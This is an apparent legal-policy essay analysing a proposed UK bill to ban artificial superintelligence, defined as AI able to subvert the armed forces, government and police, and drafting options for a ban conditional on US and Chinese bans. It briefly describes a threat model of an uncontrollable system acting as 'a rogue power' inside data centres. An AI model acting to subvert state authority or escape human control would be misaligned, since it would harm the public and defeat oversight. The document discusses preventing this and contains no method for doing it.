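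How long a treaty promise lasts depends largely on the treaty's withdrawal clause. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the naval treaty of 1922. The nuclear test-ban treaty would allow a member to leave after six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Some treaty obligations continue after a state leaves. Britain left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in April 2025, but investments made before then remain protected for another 20 years. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state generally cannot leave without the other members' consent unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

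Ministers can normally give notice to withdraw from a treaty without asking Parliament. But the Supreme Court held in 2017 that they needed an Act before starting to leave the European Union, because leaving would remove a source of domestic law and rights that Parliament had created. It is doubtful that a similar argument would protect a treaty on superintelligence, since the judges stressed how unusual the European treaties were.

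If Britain broke such a treaty, the other members could protest, retaliate or, after a serious breach, suspend their own obligations. Suspending a ban would be an awkward response to one country's dangerous project, because it would allow more such projects. Still, a government would find it harder to drop a ban quietly if it had to give public notice and face its allies than if it only had to leave a commencement order unsigned. Britain would owe other countries no such duty if each had only passed its own ban, without a treaty.

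## What British ban on superintelligence has been proposed?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, now before Parliament, would ban superintelligence in Britain whether or not other countries did the same. Under clause 40, the whole Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent. The bill would also require British ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

The bill comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the bill. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026.

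An MP can introduce a bill with only a title and a short summary, and Parallel Parliament warns that Parliament's records may not include the full text of such a bill. The details of this bill are in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-clause draft. The group may have revised the draft slightly before September. The definition quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a legal news report, has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", but the meaning is the same.

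### Power over the state, not intelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with humans, as Rough (2026) does in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Clause 3 of the bill instead counts an AI system as an ASI system if it could seriously harm Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work.

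The definition would, oddly, exclude a system that outdid every human scientist but had no means of getting past the army or the police, yet it might include a much narrower system built only to break into military networks. The drafters presumably chose this test because it describes the danger they fear, and because a court may find it easier to judge than "more intelligent than humans". It is still hard to apply, because nobody can safely try out a system on the armed forces. A court would have to rely on experts' predictions of what the system could do.

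### The offences and penalties

Clause 7 contains the main offence. A person commits it by intentionally doing work designed to develop an ASI system or to help someone else develop one, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Under clause 8, a person is reckless only if they fail to consider a substantial risk, or decide to carry on despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted differently.

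| Clause | Offence | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing an ASI system, or helping to, intentionally or recklessly | Life in prison |
| 9 | Intentionally deploying or operating an ASI system | Life in prison |
| 13 | Failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe, without a reasonable excuse | A fine, with the amount left to regulations |
| 14 | Intentionally doing research of a kind that ministers have listed as an "ASI precursor accelerant" | Life in prison |

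The maximum fine for a company under clauses 7, 9 and 14 is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The court must also order that the model, the data and code behind it and the hardware that ran it be forfeited and then destroyed, unless someone needs them as evidence or for an investigation.

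A company charged with intentional development could not defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits, was following a voluntary safety code or was doing the work as a sideline to other research. Clause 22 treats anyone partly responsible for another person's offence, which could include managers, as having committed it too, unless they can show that they did not intend it, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The ban on developing and running ASI also binds the Crown, so ministers could not build a system in a government laboratory.

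Clause 38 limits the ban to work for which a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A London company that trained a model in a foreign data centre might commit an offence if it organised much of the project from London. A project carried out wholly abroad would be legal, even if the people behind it had left Britain to avoid the ban.

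### What would start at once and what would wait

Clause 40 is the kind of commencement clause that gives ministers the least control. It brings the Act into force after a fixed three months instead of letting a minister choose the date, so a Home Secretary who disliked the Act could not stop it from taking effect. Only another Act could postpone it. Three months is one month longer than the usual minimum, but still short for a law that requires officials to supervise a whole industry.

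But much of the bill needs regulations before it can do anything, and for most of them the draft sets no deadline.

| Clause | What the Home Secretary must do | Deadline | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | List computing power as a resource to monitor | None | Suppliers need not record who uses their AI chips |
| 5 | List four dangerous skills | None | Prosecutors cannot use progress in those skills as a presumption of risk |
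| 6 | List automated AI research as an "accelerant" | None | Clause 14 forbids nothing |
| 13 | Prescribe precautions for AI developers | None | Nobody can commit the offence of ignoring them |
| 23 and 24 | Set up schemes for self-reporting and whistleblowers | Six months after Royal Assent | People who come forward lack protection |

The four skills are carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The test for each is whether a system can do it without meaningful human direction. Before making the regulations on precautions, the Home Secretary would also have to lay before Parliament a statement of the threats they address and the evidence that the regulations would work. This requirement is sensible, but a reluctant minister could use it to justify a long delay.

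Delay would matter most for clause 14. It is aimed at AI systems that do AI research with little human control, and companies are already moving towards such systems. In a letter in late November, the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, told the Prime Minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Clause 14 would therefore probably affect more of today's work than any other offence in the bill. But it would apply to nothing on the day the Act came into force unless the Home Secretary had already made the regulations.

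The drafters could easily fix this by listing automated AI research in the bill itself, since clause 6 already defines it in detail, from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. As drafted, the Home Secretary "must" make the regulations that list it. A court would probably declare a long delay unlawful, as the Supreme Court did over the Scottish patients' right of appeal, but getting that declaration could take years.

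The core ban in clause 7 does not depend on any of these regulations. The draft gives improving a listed skill or working on a listed accelerant only as examples of helping to develop ASI, so other work could also count. Police could investigate from the first day, and inspectors could enter business premises if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds for suspicion. But without the regulations, prosecutors would have to prove from scratch that a project was designed to produce ASI or ran a substantial risk of producing it. This would be much harder if the company said it was building a better assistant than if it had announced that it was trying to build ASI.

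The draft also has some drafting problems that a parliamentary committee would need to fix. Clause 20 sets the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions, but it refers to the wrong part of clause 13, so on a strict reading that offence has no penalty.

### A duty to seek a worldwide ban

Under clause 32, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is to prohibit ASI worldwide and to monitor and restrict its precursors. The agreement should provide for inspection and enforcement, let other states join later and allow members to put pressure on those that stay out.

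Other clauses set a timetable for this. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and engage with the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China is not mentioned, though ministers could include any other state they thought appropriate. Ministers would report to Parliament each year on their efforts to negotiate, and the first report would have to set out Britain's negotiating aims.

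This is a duty to try, since no British Act can make foreign governments agree. A government could satisfy it by holding two meetings a year that produced no agreement, and a court would be unlikely to examine how hard it had negotiated. The annual report is probably more useful, because it would give MPs a regular occasion to ask what had happened, which the Easter Act never did.

The outcome of the talks would not affect when the British ban started. The ban would stay in force if the talks failed, though an agreement might require changes to it if they succeeded.

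### The bill's progress

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion as "Artificial superintelligence". According to Out-Law, Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that nobody knew how to keep one under human control.

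Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, asking him to support the bill. They also wanted him to pursue an international agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

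The government had already refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach. It was, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Without government support, a Ten Minute Rule bill rarely gets any further. The few private members' bills that progress are mostly those whose sponsors won priority in an annual ballot. MPs often introduce the rest to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes.

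Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. It was not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament listed for that day, or the 28 it listed for 4 December. The Commons has set aside seven more Fridays for such bills, the last on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Even if the bill is listed for one of them, it will probably be behind others that use up the time.

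MPs also raised the subject in other ways. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation covering the whole AI industry (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its chair, Sobel, also wants a single AI regulator. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety. The next day's Commons business included a debate led by Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

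By the end of November the government's tone had changed, though its position on a ban had not. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees, that AI able to improve itself without human direction had come a lot closer in recent months. He set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to call the Manchester Compact:

- humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
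- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors

Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, replied that these echoed many of the principles in his committee's report. None of these is a prohibition. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention Sobel's bill. It promises a new Cabinet committee on AI and a law on cyber security, but no law on the development of advanced models.

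Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Rough records that the government had introduced no such bill by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal content, but it had not used them by then either.

### The case for acting first

Sobel's argument in the Commons was about British security. If no one could control a superintelligence, the country that housed it would have an enemy inside its own infrastructure, and that is a reason to forbid it at home whatever other countries do. On this view, a ban is like a rule against storing explosives in a city centre, which is worth having even if a neighbouring city has no such rule.

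The comparison fails if the danger crosses borders, as Sobel believes it would. A system that could defeat Britain's armed forces from a data centre in Leeds could probably do so from one in Texas. A British ban would remove only the risk from projects in Britain. The most capable models come mainly from American companies, and the best open ones from China, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. So the security argument justifies a British ban, but not the claim that the ban would make Britain safe.

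Supporters also argue that Britain could lead other countries. ControlAI describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and the 70 signatories want Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing". Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the longer governments delay international talks, the greater the danger of losing control. In January, a peer urged ministers both to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion a global prohibition (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

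The best precedent they have offered is British embryo research. In a Lords debate later that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker recalled Baroness Harding's point about the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Britain set this limit before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and it became a model for other countries.

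The 14-day limit on growing embryos is a good example of one country's rule spreading, and it supports acting early, while researchers would still have little to give up. But no country thought that growing embryos for longer would let it dominate the others, whereas many governments and companies think advanced AI would let them do so, and the companies have already invested heavily. The speaker also cited arms control treaties, which are a closer comparison, but states generally negotiated those together.

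A government also has a weaker case for asking others to forbid something that is still legal at home. The same argument failed with the Easter Act 1928, but Britain had then made only a conditional offer. A British ban in force would at least show that Britain had accepted the drawbacks, and other countries could copy its definitions and inspection powers.

### The case for acting only with others

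A ban that took effect once other countries banned superintelligence would rest on the government's stated reasons for caution, though the government has not argued for one. A minister told the Lords in February that the government would legislate on AI where necessary, but carefully, "without stifling innovation and keeping the United Kingdom globally competitive" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). When Lord Goldsmith, one of the 70 signatories, asked in September about an international approach to superintelligence, the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood pointed to joint research with the United States, the European Union and others on risks. He said that in Britain, existing regulators would deal with most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

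Burnham put more weight on agreement between countries. He told the Liaison Committee that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and wanted to use its G20 presidency to bring others together. A Prime Minister leading the G20 has some reason not to pass a law beforehand that most other members would reject.

The economic worry is that Britain would end up like the Cornish fishermen Fryer described, who kept Sunday free only for other boats to come and take the fish. If Britain alone banned work that might lead to superintelligence, companies could move their researchers to California. Britain would then lose the jobs and tax, and it might also lose influence. Burnham could telephone the chair of Google DeepMind about the risks that weekend partly because Britain and the company matter to each other. The work would continue under another government, perhaps with weaker supervision.

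Clauses 13 and 14 of the bill reach into ordinary AI development, and the penalty for breaching clause 14 would be life in prison. Companies would probably leave Britain well before a court had decided what clause 14 meant. Few honest businesses would leave if the bill stopped only projects aimed at overpowering the state.

Some people who want to stop superintelligence altogether also start with the most powerful countries. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, have drafted an international agreement built around a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power used to train AI, forbid some kinds of research, and track AI chips so that they could check on one another, since the researchers assume little trust between them. A British ban could make Britain an early member, but it could not replace any of these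 measures, and the danger would remain for as long as either the United States or China stayed out.

Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic, an American AI company, had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a British committee cannot read such a report in full, British ministers would struggle to confirm that a ban was working even in a friendly country. Supporters of acting first can therefore argue that a government that made its own ban conditional on proof from abroad might never get enough of it.

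Sobel and Burnham both want an international agreement. Sobel would ban superintelligence in Britain before an agreement is reached, while Burnham's plan contains no ban. A ban that Parliament passed now but that came into force later would be a compromise between them, with some of the credibility of Sobel's ban and fewer of its drawbacks.

### A possible American counterpart

US legislators have also proposed a ban, which might one day match Britain's. Perrigo (2026) reported on it alongside Sobel's bill in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal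 agency had rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. The summary mentions no condition that other countries act first. Its definition of superintelligence is wider than the British one, because it covers systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks as well as those able to disempower humanity or undermine the US government. A system could therefore be illegal in the United States but legal in Britain. Out-Law thought the bill unlikely to make progress against the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

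## How would a ban conditional on foreign bans take effect?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would not wait for other countries, so showing how a conditional ban would take effect requires a hypothetical example. Suppose Parliament passes an Act in July 2027 that bans developing, deploying or operating ASI. The ban is to start once the United States and China have comparable bans in force. In 2029 a government opposed to the ban takes office. An American ban takes effect in 2030 and a Chinese one in September 2031.

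Parliament could use any of the four model clauses below. In each, "the prohibition" means the British ban and "the condition" means that both foreign bans are in force.

- Clause A, a power: "The prohibition comes into force on such day as the Secretary of State may by regulations appoint, once satisfied that the condition is met."
- Clause B, a duty: "Once satisfied that the condition is met, the Secretary of State must by regulations bring the prohibition into force within three months."
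- Clause C, an automatic trigger: "The prohibition comes into force on the 28th day after the Superintelligence Treaty enters into force for the United States and China."
- Clause D, a backstop date: "The prohibition comes into force on 1 January 2032, or on any earlier day that the Secretary of State appoints once satisfied that the condition is met. Regulations may postpone the 2032 date by up to a year at a time, but only if each House has approved them in draft."

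Clause C needs a treaty that Parliament can name. The *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* could identify its treaty as the one "signed at Kigali on 5 December 2023" because Britain and Rwanda had signed it before the Act passed. The example therefore assumes that Britain, the United States and China sign a treaty early in 2027, and that it takes effect for the United States and China on 1 October 2031. Clause C does not require the treaty to be in force for Britain, because that would let a government opposed to the ban block it by refusing to ratify.

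No court has ruled on clauses like these. The predictions about judges are inferences from cases on commencement, asylum and extradition.

### If the condition is never met

If China never passes a ban, the British ban stays out of force under clauses A, B and C, and a government that opposes it need do nothing to block it. A minister who wanted to start the ban early could not lawfully do so. An AI company could ask a court to cancel any regulations that started it, because no rational minister could be satisfied that China had acted.

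That protection exists only if the condition is in the Act. In 2003 ministers stopped requiring the United States to show that there was a case to answer when it asked Britain to extradite someone. They told Parliament that a new treaty with the United States would be fully ratified early in 2004. Two years later the United States had still not ratified it and could still demand such evidence from Britain. Ian Norris, a retired British chief executive accused of fixing prices in America, argued that the one-sided arrangement was unlawful. The High Court held in *Norris v Secretary of State* (2006) that the Extradition Act 2003 did not require reciprocity, and it refused to add a condition that Parliament had left out.

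Clause D has the opposite default. The ban starts on 1 January 2032 even though China has done nothing, unless ministers persuade both Houses to postpone it, which they have to do again every year. Even a government that supported the ban might want a postponement, since Britain would otherwise be acting without China.

The House of Lords could block regulations that postponed the ban, because the Parliament Acts let the Commons override the Lords on bills but not on regulations. Peers seldom reject regulations, but they might reject these because Parliament had already passed the ban. A government that opposed the ban and had a large Commons majority might therefore find it safer to repeal it than to keep postponing it.

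### If the condition is met only in part

Suppose the Chinese ban covers companies but exempts the armed forces. Under clauses A and B, the minister must decide whether it is "comparable" to a British ban that binds the Crown. A minister who opposed the British ban could reasonably say no, while one who favoured it might be able to say yes.

The Act could settle much of this in advance. It could list the conduct that a foreign ban must forbid, state whether the ban must cover the military, and provide that differences in penalties do not matter. It would also need to count a ban made by government regulations, in case China did not use a statute. The hardest question is whether a foreign ban counts if the country does not enforce it. If the minister may consider enforcement, a minister who opposes the British ban can cite secret intelligence that neither Parliament nor the public can check.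 If the minister may not consider it, Britain might have to bring its ban into force in response to a foreign ban that is not enforced.

Clause C avoids arguments about what is comparable, but it could start the ban too early or too late. Unless the treaty forbade reservations, which are formal statements that exempt a country from part of a treaty, China could ratify it with one that kept its army outside the ban, and the British ban would still start. If both countries instead passed bans without ratifying the treaty, the British ban would never start. This could easily happen in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present and an ordinary law does not.

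Under clause D, if ministers asked for a postponement, the two Houses would judge whether a partial Chinese ban was good enough. The Houses could consider any factor, including British jobs.

### If the condition is met but the minister refuses

In October 2031 both foreign bans are in force, and the minister still does not want a British one. Under Clause A, the minister can easily delay by saying that Britain should first see how the foreign bans work and reconsider in a year or two. After the High Court's British Medical Association ruling (2022), a court would probably interfere only in an extreme case, and even then it would send the decision back to the same minister. The power to start the ban would survive, however, so a government elected in 2033 or 2034 could use it without a new Act.

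Clause B gives the minister much less discretion. A minister who admits that the condition is met must start the ban within three months, and a court could probably order the minister to do so. In the Fire Brigades Union case, Lord Nicholls left open the possibility of such an order if an Act used clearer language than "may".

A minister could avoid bringing the ban into force by never being "satisfied" that the condition had been met. Parliament could make this harder by requiring the minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within 60 days of either foreign ban taking effect and every year after that. Failing to publish would then be a breach of duty, and claimants could challenge the written reasons. Parliament could also drop the words "once satisfied", so that the duty to bring the ban into force arose as soon as the condition was met. Judges would then have to decide for themselves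 whether the Chinese and British bans were comparable, which they would probably be reluctant to do.

Under clause C, the ban starts automatically on 29 October 2031, so the minister cannot delay it by refusing to bring it into force. The minister could still leave it with too few inspectors.

Under clause D, the ban starts on 1 January 2032 unless both Houses agree to wait. A court would declare a postponement invalid if either House had not approved it. Regulations that both Houses had approved could still be challenged, because the High Court accepted in *Norris* that courts must decide whether regulations are lawful even after Parliament has voted for them. But the judges also stressed that they could not review whether what the Houses had approved was sound. In that case, the Lords had voted 120 to 50 against removing the United States from the list of countries excused from providing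 evidence. A claimant who challenged a delay that both Houses had just approved would probably lose.

### If Parliament repeals the Act

Parliament could repeal the ban under any of the four clauses, before or after it starts, so what matters in practice is how long repeal takes. It took almost 17 months after the 2024 election to repeal the Rwanda Act, through one small part of a large bill. Hansard's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill* (2025) records MPs examining the repeal clause in committee by March 2025, and the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* received Royal Assent that December.

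At the same pace, a government elected in the middle of 2029 would finish the repeal by the end of 2030, months before the Chinese ban took effect. Under clauses B, C and D, repealing the law this early is probably its safest course, because while China has no ban, ministers can tell Parliament that the law's condition has not been met. Once both foreign bans exist, they would have to explain why Britain should be the country that backs out.

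If Parliament repealed the ban after it took effect, people who had already broken it could still face trial. Under section 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978, repeal does not normally cancel liability for an offence committed while the law was in force.

| | A: "may" | B: "must" | C: treaty trigger | D: backstop date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The minister | The minister, with some control by the courts | The United States and China, by ratifying | Both Houses, if ministers ask for a delay |
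| Condition never met | No ban | No ban | No ban | Ban starts in January 2032 unless both Houses postpone it |
| Met in part | Minister judges; an opposed one can refuse | Minister judges; an opposed one needs a rational reason | Ban starts only if the treaty is in force, even with exemptions | Ban starts unless both Houses postpone it |
| Met, but the minister refuses | No ban | Ban starts if a court orders it | Ban starts in October 2031 | Ban starts in January 2032 unless both Houses postpone it |
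| Parliament repeals the Act | No ban | No ban | Ban never starts, or ends | Ban never starts, or ends |
| Most a court could probably do | Order the minister to reconsider | Order the minister to start the ban | Declare that the ban is in force | Strike down an unlawful postponement |
| What an opposed government must do to stop the ban | Consider it now and then, and decline | Find a rational reason not to be satisfied, or repeal | Repeal | Win a vote in both Houses every year, or repeal |

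### How closely courts check a minister's view of another country

Clauses A and B depend on what the minister is "satisfied" of. Courts have dealt with similar wording in asylum law, where ministers may list countries as generally safe to speed up the removal of people from them. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Jamar Brown (Jamaica)) v Secretary of State* (2015) concerned a power to list a country if the Home Secretary was "satisfied" that there was "in general" no serious risk of persecution there. Jamaica was listed, although gay people and other sexual minorities, perhaps 5% to 10% of the population, faced a serious risk.

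The Home Secretary argued that a country could be safe in general if most people in it were safe. The court disagreed and held that persecution was a general feature of a country if a recognisable section of the community regularly faced it, so listing Jamaica as safe was unlawful. Lord Toulson saw no way to choose a percentage at which a minority became large enough to count. He also thought that leaving the matter to the minister's judgement would not solve the problem if the minister had no standard to apply either.

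An earlier case, *Javed* (2001), concerned the listing of Pakistan. The Court of Appeal said ministers had considerable latitude, because rational people could disagree on the same evidence about whether a country was generally safe. It still overturned the listing, which both Houses had approved, because the evidence clearly showed that women in Pakistan were at serious risk.

The two cases suggest that a court would decide what "comparable" meant and leave the minister to judge whether the American and Chinese laws fitted that meaning. A minister who thought that a foreign ban had to carry a life sentence, for example, might have misread the Act, but it would be much harder to challenge one who doubted that China would enforce its ban. The claimants in both asylum cases also had an easier task, because they were attacking a finding that a minister had already made, whereas someone trying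 to bring the British ban into force would have to show that no rational minister could still have doubts.

Extradition is a closer parallel, because the minister was responding to changes in foreign law. In 2002 the European Union agreed on a fast-track arrest warrant, and each member state had to pass its own law to use it. When the British Act came into force on 1 January 2004, only seven other members were ready, and the Home Secretary put only those seven on the fast-track list. Ministers added others as they passed their laws. Germany passed its law in August 2004 and was added in March 2005. The Act did not require reciprocity, but in practice ministers used it as their test for listing a country.

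In July 2005 Germany's constitutional court struck down the German law because it did not protect German citizens well enough. Germany could no longer use the fast track to hand suspects to Britain, but Britain kept Germany on its list. Oliver, who was wanted in Munich over forged cheques, argued that the Home Secretary had to remove Germany from it.

In *Oliver v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2006), Lord Justice Laws rejected the claim in the High Court because Germany was preparing a new law and the minister was entitled to prefer persuasion to retaliation. He said that Britain might at some point have to stop cooperating, but that a court would need "an overwhelming case" to rule that this point had come. He accepted that a court could, in principle, order a minister to change the list. Spain, by contrast, refused several German requests because the Spanish constitution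 allowed extradition only on the basis of reciprocity.

If a foreign ban had gaps or was under challenge in that country's courts, *Oliver* would help a British minister who wanted more time or, if the Act's wording allowed it, one who wanted to start the British ban anyway. None of the four clauses deals with a foreign ban that ends later. If China repealed its ban in 2033, the British one would stay in force until Parliament changed it. The Act could let ministers suspend the British ban in that case, with the approval of both Houses.

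Judges are most cautious when a decision concerns defence or relations with other states. In September 2024 ministers suspended many licences to export arms to Israel, but kept allowing exports of British F-35 fighter jet parts to a shared international pool from which Israel could draw. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that this broke several treaties. The High Court declined to decide whether it did, because the treaties were not part of domestic law and the judges considered foreign relations and national security the responsibility of a government answerable to voters. On a disputed point of international law that affected foreign relations, they would ask only whether the government's view was tenable. The Court of Appeal left that ruling in place in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State* (2025).

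A minister might therefore argue that starting the ban would damage an alliance or leave Britain militarily exposed. Under clause A this argument would probably succeed, because the minister has a free choice once the condition is met. Under clause B it should fail if the minister accepts that the foreign bans are comparable, because the duty has no exception for diplomacy or defence. Judges also could not refuse to interpret the condition, because it would be in a British Act, unlike the treaties Al-Haq relied on.

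### What a conclusive certificate would change

The Act could make a minister's certificate conclusive on whether the condition is met. British law already uses such certificates in foreign affairs. Under section 21 of the State Immunity Act 1978, the Foreign Secretary's certificate is conclusive evidence of whether a country counts as a state for certain purposes, so judges do not have to decide which governments Britain recognises.

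The Rwanda Act went further because Parliament itself, in section 2, required every official and court to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. Courts could not consider a claim that Rwanda would break its treaty with Britain, but they could still hear compelling evidence that a particular person would be in danger there. Lawyers still looked for ways round the rule. The charity Asylum Aid challenged the government's guidance, which EIN, an immigration law information service, describes as telling officials to ignore evidence of risk. The new government later promised to withdraw the guidance along with the Act.

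A conclusive certificate that the condition was met would be useful for a superintelligence ban, because without one every defendant might argue that the Chinese law was not comparable and that the British ban had therefore never lawfully started. But if a certificate that the condition was not met were also conclusive, a minister who opposed the ban could defeat clause B by signing one every year. The Act should therefore make only positive certificates conclusive and leave a refusal open to challenge.

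Courts might not accept even a positive certificate as final. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a clause protecting a surveillance tribunal's decisions from review did not prevent judges from correcting its legal errors. Judges might likewise correct a certificate based on a misreading of "comparable". To prevent this, Parliament would have to exclude review in the plainest words, and a company facing a fine of 10% of its turnover would challenge that wording in court.

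### Why people must be able to know the start date

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from convicting someone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 7 also requires the law to define an offence clearly enough for people to know what will make them liable, if necessary with the help of court decisions. Both rules apply to when an offence starts as well as to what it forbids.

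This rules out some ways of writing an automatic trigger. Suppose the Act said the ban "comes into force when the United States and China have comparable bans", with no treaty or order required. An engineer in London would need to understand Chinese law to know whether their work risked a life sentence. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, which expert witnesses usually have to prove, so one court might find that the ban had started in September 2031 and another that it had not started at all. A conviction on that basis would probably breach Article 7.

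Clauses A and B avoid the problem because the minister names a day in published regulations, and clause D puts the date in the Act. Clause C can also make the date certain, because a modern treaty normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that records ratifications and announces when the treaty takes effect. For example, the Rwanda Act started on the day its treaty was ratified, and the government's statute website gives the exact date.

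A same-day start was acceptable for a law addressed to officials and courts, but a crime punishable by life imprisonment calls for some warning, so clause C gives 28 days. Parliament could also require someone to publish the date. If that person is a minister, the ban should not depend on publication, because the minister could block it by not publishing. The Clerk of the Parliaments, who already writes the date of Royal Assent on every Act, would be a safer choice.

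Article 7 also means that a minister who opposes the ban can lose in court and still gain from the delay. If judges ruled in 2033 that the minister should have started the ban in 2031, they could order it to start but could not make it apply to the two years in between. Development in those years would go unpunished unless it broke another law. The High Court made a similar point in *Oliver*, where an order to remove Germany from the list would have affected only the future.

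### Starting everything except the ban

Parliament could bring monitoring, inspections and the duty to negotiate into force at Royal Assent and hold back only the prohibition. ControlAI's draft divides easily into stages, though some clauses would need changes because the drafters assumed that the main offences would already be in force.

| Clause of the draft | What could start at Royal Assent | Change needed |
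|---|---|---|
| 12 | Designated suppliers of computing power record who uses it, how much and for what | List computing power in the Act, instead of waiting for regulations |
| 25 | Inspectors enter business premises and test AI systems | Allow inspections on suspicion of ASI work, since it would not yet be an offence |
| 29 | Ministers order a developer to stop dangerous work for up to six months, renewable | List the dangerous skills in the Act |
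| 32 and 33 | Ministers seek a worldwide ban and hold two international meetings a year | None |
| 34 | Ministers prepare emergency plans within six months and test them twice a year | None |
| 35 | Ministers report to Parliament every year on risks and negotiations | Add a reasoned finding on whether the condition is met |

Clause 29 is the most useful of these before a ban takes effect. Ministers could use it whether or not a developer had broken the law, as long as they reasonably believed that one of the listed skills posed a material risk to national security and that an order was necessary. Ignoring the order would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A willing government could stop a particular project in 2028, before any foreign ban existed. But ministers would not have to use this power, so the clause would have little effect under a government that opposed the Act.

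Staging would change the example most under clause A. If none of the Act were in force, the government elected in 2029 could leave it that way. With staging, that government would inherit duties already in force and would need a repeal Act to end them. It could do the minimum, holding perfunctory meetings and publishing thin reports, but it could not lawfully stop. MPs could also debate its annual finding on the foreign bans, and claimants could challenge that finding in court.

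If the condition were never met, Britain would still have records of who was using large amounts of computing power, and inspectors with some experience of testing AI systems. If it were met, the ban could start with an inspectorate already at work, and ministers would find it harder to argue that they needed more time to prepare.

Companies would pay for years of monitoring without knowing whether a ban would follow, and some might move their computing abroad. A government opposed to the ban could also cite the monitoring as proof that Britain was already controlling the risk and did not need the ban.

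### What waiting costs

In the example, developing ASI would remain lawful under the Act from July 2027 until at least October 2031. Other laws would still apply, and an emergency direction could stop a particular project if the power to issue one were in force. A company that expected the ban to begin soon would have a reason to hurry, because Article 7 would protect work it finished before then.

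A company that finished an ASI system in that period, say in August 2031, could switch it off before the ban started and keep the files, because ControlAI's draft apparently does not make possession alone a crime. A court could order the files destroyed only after convicting someone of an offence. This gap is small if a ban starts at once, since few people could lawfully have such a system. A ban that waited four years would need a rule requiring owners to declare and surrender any system they had built in the meantime.

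Waiting can also prevent every ban from starting. Suppose the American ban takes effect only once the Chinese ban is in force, and the Chinese ban only once the American one is. Both conditions would be met if both bans were in force, but neither ban can start first, so neither can ever take effect, even though both countries have passed one. The British Act, which requires both of those bans to be in force, would not take effect either. Britain could not break the deadlock by going first, because neither of the other laws depends on what Britain does.

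The Seal Fishery Act 1875 avoided this deadlock by letting ministers count rules that other countries "will make". For criminal bans, a common start date would be clearer. Each country's law could start 90 days after the last of the three countries had passed its own. The trigger would then be passing the laws, which each country can do by itself, rather than bringing them into force, which depends on the others. A treaty can also set a common start date by taking effect for all its members on the same day.

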